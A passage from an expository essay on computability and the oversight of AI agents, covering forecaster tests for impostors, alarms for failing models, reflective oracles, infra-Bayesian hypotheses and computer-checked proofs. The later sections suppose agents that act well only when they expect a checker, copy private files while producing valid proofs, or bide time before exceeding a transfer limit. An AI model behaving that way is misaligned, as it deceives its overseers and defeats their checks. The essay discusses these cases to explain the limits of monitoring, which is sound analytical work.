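3. It follows that G(F′) is true, so I know that it is true.
4. But with the added statement, my reasoning is equivalent to F′, which cannot prove G(F′). This is a contradiction.

Penrose blamed the assumption that a formal system captures human reasoning. Chalmers instead blamed the certainty about one's own soundness in step 2, because it leads to a contradiction even without any assumption about programs. An example is the sentence "I do not believe this sentence." A reasoner who believed it would be inconsistent, so a reasoner who is certain of being consistent concludes that they do not believe it. That conclusion is the sentence itself, so they now believe it and have contradicted themselves. On this view,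 people may well be sound, but they can't be certain of it in the way the argument requires.

*Paradigms for computation* places Penrose among many thinkers who inferred from incompleteness that computers could never do various things. Computers have since produced a large amount of original mathematics, so the ability to discover theorems is no evidence that someone is more than a program. This does not refute Penrose's narrower conclusion that mathematicians use no procedure they could know to be sound, because a program can also find proofs by methods that nobody has shown to be sound.

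In *Why you'll never know whether Roger Penrose is a computer*, Glymour and Kelly (1990) argued that introspection could not settle whether someone is a computer. Mathematicians may share a strong feeling that a proof is valid, but an algorithm they all had in common would give them the same feeling. If the feeling justifies a belief when no algorithm produces it, it justifies the belief equally well when one does.

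They then argued that observing behaviour could not settle the question either. People can observe only a finite sample of what mathematicians do, and any finite sample fits both a computable process and an uncomputable one. Even a scientist who observed Penrose's responses forever and could keep revising the verdict would have no method that eventually gave the right answer for every possible pattern of responses. This holds whether or not the scientist is computable, for the same reasons as with endless streams of data.

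That result assumes that Penrose's responses could follow any pattern. Knowledge of the brain could narrow the possibilities, much as knowledge of chips does for AI systems. Penrose, responding to Glymour and Kelly, did not see how anyone could do without physical realism, and expected a theory of the mind to need new, non-algorithmic physics. If biologists instead traced mathematical reasoning entirely to processes that a computer can simulate, Penrose's claim would lose most of its appeal, although the behaviour would still fit both views.

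### Testing forecasters who may know nothing

If an agent makes forecasts, an overseer can compare them with events without knowing how the agent made them. In *Expressible inspections*, Hu and Shmaya (2013) studied whether such a comparison can distinguish an expert who knows the true probabilities from an impostor who knows nothing about the source and chooses forecasts strategically.

In each period, the forecaster states a probability for every possible outcome, and then one of them occurs. A test is a rule that can reject the forecaster at any time, based only on the forecasts and outcomes so far. Hu and Shmaya required the rule to be computable because a test resembles a contract, and the parties need a definite procedure for deciding whether the forecaster has broken it.

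Impostors can easily pass simple tests. Suppose the outcomes are bits, and the forecaster gets a credit when the outcome it considered more likely occurs and a penalty when it doesn't. The test rejects the forecaster if, after some minimum number of periods, penalties exceed credits by more than a fixed fraction of the number of periods.

An impostor can pass by announcing either 1/4 or 3/4 as the probability of a 1, favouring the one with the better record so far. For example, suppose its forecasts of 3/4 have been wrong six more times than right, and its forecasts of 1/4 have been wrong two more times than right. It then announces 1/4 with probability 6/8 and 3/4 with probability 2/8. If the minimum number of periods is large enough, this impostor is very likely to pass, whatever the source.

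Earlier work had shown that some impostor can beat every test of this general kind, but not how much computing power that takes. Hu and Shmaya answered that question with two theorems. In both, a source is any process, computable or not, whose probabilities for the next outcome are always rational numbers, and the forecasts are rational too.

- **Computable impostors:** For every ε > 0, there is a computable test that rejects a true expert with probability less than ε on every source. For every computable impostor, there is also a computable source on which this test rejects the impostor with probability greater than 1 − ε.
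- **Impostors with a halting oracle:** Take any computable test that rejects a true expert with probability less than ε on every source. For every δ > 0, some strategy that is computable with a halting oracle makes the test reject the impostor with probability less than ε + δ on every source.

The proof of the first theorem turns each impostor's forecasts against it. For impostors who do not randomise, it goes as follows:

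1. List all programs, numbered from 0. For program m, write a sequence of outcomes by always choosing the outcome that the program considers least likely.
2. Each outcome in the sequence has a forecast probability of at most one half. A long enough sequence therefore has a total forecast probability below ε/2ᵐ⁺¹.
3. Reject any forecaster who sees exactly this sequence after giving it a total probability below ε/2ᵐ⁺¹. A true expert has less than that chance of being rejected for program m, so the chances for all programs together add up to less than ε.
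4. Some programs on the list never produce forecasts. The test avoids waiting for them by running every program a little further in each period, and it applies each rejection rule once it has worked out the sequence.

Hu and Shmaya showed that such a test can even run in time proportional to the length of the record, because it can postpone a rejection without cancelling it. A slow overseer can therefore expose an impostor with far more computing power, although the rejection may come extremely late.

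The guarantee covers only one source for each impostor. Program m will fail the test on a source that prints the sequence for m and then tosses coins, but it may pass on the source the overseer faces. Passing the test therefore does not show that a forecaster knows the source.

The test must also have no deadline. If it ends after a fixed number of periods, an impostor can search a finite collection of strategies for one that is likely to pass whatever happens. Without a deadline, the impostor's first forecast has to fit a plan that works for every possible length of the test. In the second theorem, the impostor uses a halting oracle to identify which forecasts leave such a plan open.

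An overseer with a halting oracle could run a test that exposes impostors that have the same oracle, but an impostor with an oracle one level higher could pass any such test.

### Noticing that every model has failed

An overseer can test its own models in a similar way, because a model that gives probabilities also implies how large its errors should be. Suppose a model predicts that an AI system will accept each request with probability 0.9. If the model is right, its total loss over 1,000 requests should be about 469 bits, with a standard deviation of about 30. If the system accepts only 700 of them, the model's loss is about 1,103 bits. That is 21 standard deviations too high, so the model is almost certainly wrong.

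Bayesian updating alone would not raise this alarm, because it only compares the models with one another. Suppose the overseer's only other model gives a probability of 0.99 that the system will accept each request. After the same 1,000 requests, the evidence favours the 0.9 model by a factor of about 2⁹⁰⁰. That model gets nearly all the probability, even though the system refused three times as many requests as the model predicted.

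The overseer can guard against this by giving every model a test that a true model would fail no more than 1% of the time. If one of the models is true, the chance that they all fail is also at most 1%, however many models there are, because the true one would have to fail too.

Comparing actual loss with expected loss can't reveal that a model that always predicts 50% is wrong, because both losses are exactly one bit on every observation. The overseer has to test the model in other ways, such as checking whether the system accepts about half the requests.

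Even a clear failure of every model doesn't reveal what is missing. A system that refuses every weekend request would accept about 71% of requests spread evenly over the week, close to the record above. The overseer might notice the pattern and add a suitable model. If the refusals instead depended on a very long calculation or on a halting oracle, the overseer might see no pattern in either case. The models may also have failed because the system changed partway through or because the log is faulty. The alarm is still useful because it gives the overseer a reason to stop relying on the models and, for example, review the system's actions individually.

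### Learners that model each other

Some agents are hard to predict because they are trying to predict the overseer. For example, an inspector can search one of two warehouses, and a smuggler hides goods in one of them. If both can make a definite prediction of where the inspector will look, the smuggler will use the other warehouse, which gives the inspector a reason to look there instead.

Game theorists say that a learner's prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to what the other players actually do. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players in a repeated game who meet this condition learn to predict each other. The condition is hard to meet when the set of possible strategies is large. If both players consider every program, the best response may not itself be a program, so each player may follow a strategy that the other has ruled out.

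In 2016 Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein solved this problem using reflective oracles, which may answer at random when any definite answer would make itself false. They constructed a set of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best strategies for Bayesian learners who consider the whole set. The inspector and the smuggler could then have correct beliefs about each other, and each would choose either warehouse half the time.

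A Bayesian learner with correct beliefs can still make bad decisions in an unfamiliar environment, because it may never explore enough to discover what works. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein therefore considered learners that use Thompson sampling. Such a learner picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts for a while as though it were true. These learners converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by changing only its own strategy.

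In 2025 Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter, Leike and Taylor extended this work to a very wide range of computable games, including games whose rules the players do not know. Their oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce approximations that converge to its answers. As with the learner that settles on a verdict in the limit, nobody can generally tell when an approximation has become accurate enough, so an overseer running the program has no guarantee that the current forecast is accurate.

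A halting oracle can compute any limit-computable reflective oracle. An agent with a halting oracle could work out the overseer's forecast and do the opposite, so the theory mainly helps with agents about as powerful as the overseer.

### Hypotheses that leave the agent partly open

Kosoy has proposed a different remedy, in which the learner makes weaker claims instead of considering more powerful agents. In infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions. One of Kosoy's examples of an incomplete hypothesis is that every even-numbered bit in a stream is 1. The corresponding set contains every distribution that makes this certain. The hypothesis places no constraint on the odd-numbered bits, so they could even come from an uncomputable source.

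The learner judges each option by its worst expected result over the set. Suppose someone offers a bet that wins $1.50 if the next bit is 1 and loses $1 if it is 0. The learner accepts the bet on even-numbered bits, where the worst result is a gain of $1.50, and declines it on odd-numbered bits, where the worst result is a loss of $1. A Bayesian who treated the odd-numbered bits as coin tosses would expect to gain 25 cents on each bet and would accept every time. An agent that controlled those bits could make the Bayesian lose every one of those bets.

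A learner can consider many such hypotheses at once. If at least one of them is true, the learner's average result will eventually be about as good as that hypothesis guarantees, provided that the learner can recover from its early mistakes and certain other conditions hold. The true source does not have to be computable, because the learner only needs a computable description of the regularity it relies on. The claim that a box is an arbitration oracle also leaves many of the box's answers open.

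An overseer could use this approach to rely on a claim such as "this agent never transfers more than $1,000 a day" without assuming anything else about the agent. The claim could still be false, because an agent that has stayed within the limit for a year may be waiting for a better opportunity to exceed it. Caution about the agent's other behaviour would not reduce that risk.

### Whose computability matters

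These proposals raise the question of whether a learner ever needs hypotheses about uncomputable things. Kosoy has argued that it matters whether the reasoner's own mind can do something uncomputable, not whether the world contains hypercomputers. A computable mind can think and write about uncomputable objects, but only by manipulating symbols, which is a computable process. It can test or use its ideas only through the results of that process.

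Dai challenged Kosoy to imagine a world in which shops everywhere sold boxes that seemed to solve the halting problem without ever making a mistake. Dai asked whether Kosoy, with a computable mind, would build an AI that considered uncomputable worlds or one that used Solomonoff's prior.

Kosoy answered that the AI should certainly use the boxes. One could describe the AI as believing in uncomputable worlds, but Kosoy preferred to say that it had computable hypotheses about how the boxes' answers relate to what its sensors detect. Kosoy's reason was that nobody could ever know whether a box was a hypercomputer or one of the many other devices that would pass the same tests.

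One participant then asked whether this reasoning would also rule out belief in very powerful ordinary computers, since a human mind is too small to verify what they do. Kosoy agreed that in some sense it would, but said that people might settle for very slow verification or use interactive proofs. Another participant objected that even Turing machines go beyond the brain, which has only finite memory. Kosoy replied that a Turing machine is still a useful approximation of a brain, whereas a hypercomputer probably is not.

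Another objection was that if a learner found that all its computable models fail, it should be able to conclude that the world is not computable. Kosoy accepted that computable models might fail, but thought that a learner using them would still be doing its best, because it has no others. The learner could also include a model that makes no predictions. Kosoy added that failures might not be visible in a theory that allows for chance, because events that seem random could follow an uncomputable pattern. Kosoy called this a "hypercomputer of the gaps".

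Dai's two designs would often behave alike in practice, because an AI with only computable hypotheses can also learn to expect the boxes' answers to pass every check that anyone makes. The remaining difference is in what the AI believes about answers that nobody can check. Kosoy's view is therefore a good guide to building a predictor, but it does not show that the question about the world is meaningless.

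### Checking the work instead of the agent

An overseer can sometimes check an agent's work without modeling the agent. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics manuscripts written by an AI model. The following month, the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported that about 45% of them came with proof code that a computer can check.

A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. It doesn't matter how the author found the proof or whether anyone could have predicted it, so the checker would work just as well on a proof from the aliens' box.

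Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. If it accidentally applied only to whole numbers that are both even and odd, a valid proof would be easy to write, because no such numbers exist, but the real problem would remain unsolved. Reading the statement is usually much less work than reading the proof. When a manuscript has no proof code, people have to check every step themselves.

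A checked proof shows that a theorem is true, but not what else the agent did. An agent with internet access could copy private files while writing a flawless proof, and the checker would still accept the proof because it checks nothing else. A long series of checked proofs doesn't solve this problem, because an agent that writes valid proofs when it expects a checker and acts harmfully when it doesn't would have the same record as a trustworthy one.

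The overseer can use proofs to check some other actions. An agent might submit a program together with a proof that the program never changes any file outside a certain folder, and the overseer could refuse to run programs without such a proof. No number of trial runs could establish this, since "never" covers infinitely many possible steps. The proof would hold only if its description of the computer were accurate, and the program could still write false information inside the folder.

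Many of the actions an overseer worries about have no such formal description. Whether an email misleads its reader depends on what the reader already believes and how they interpret it. Until someone can define "misleading" precisely, the agent cannot prove that its email isn't misleading, and the overseer must judge the email in some other way.
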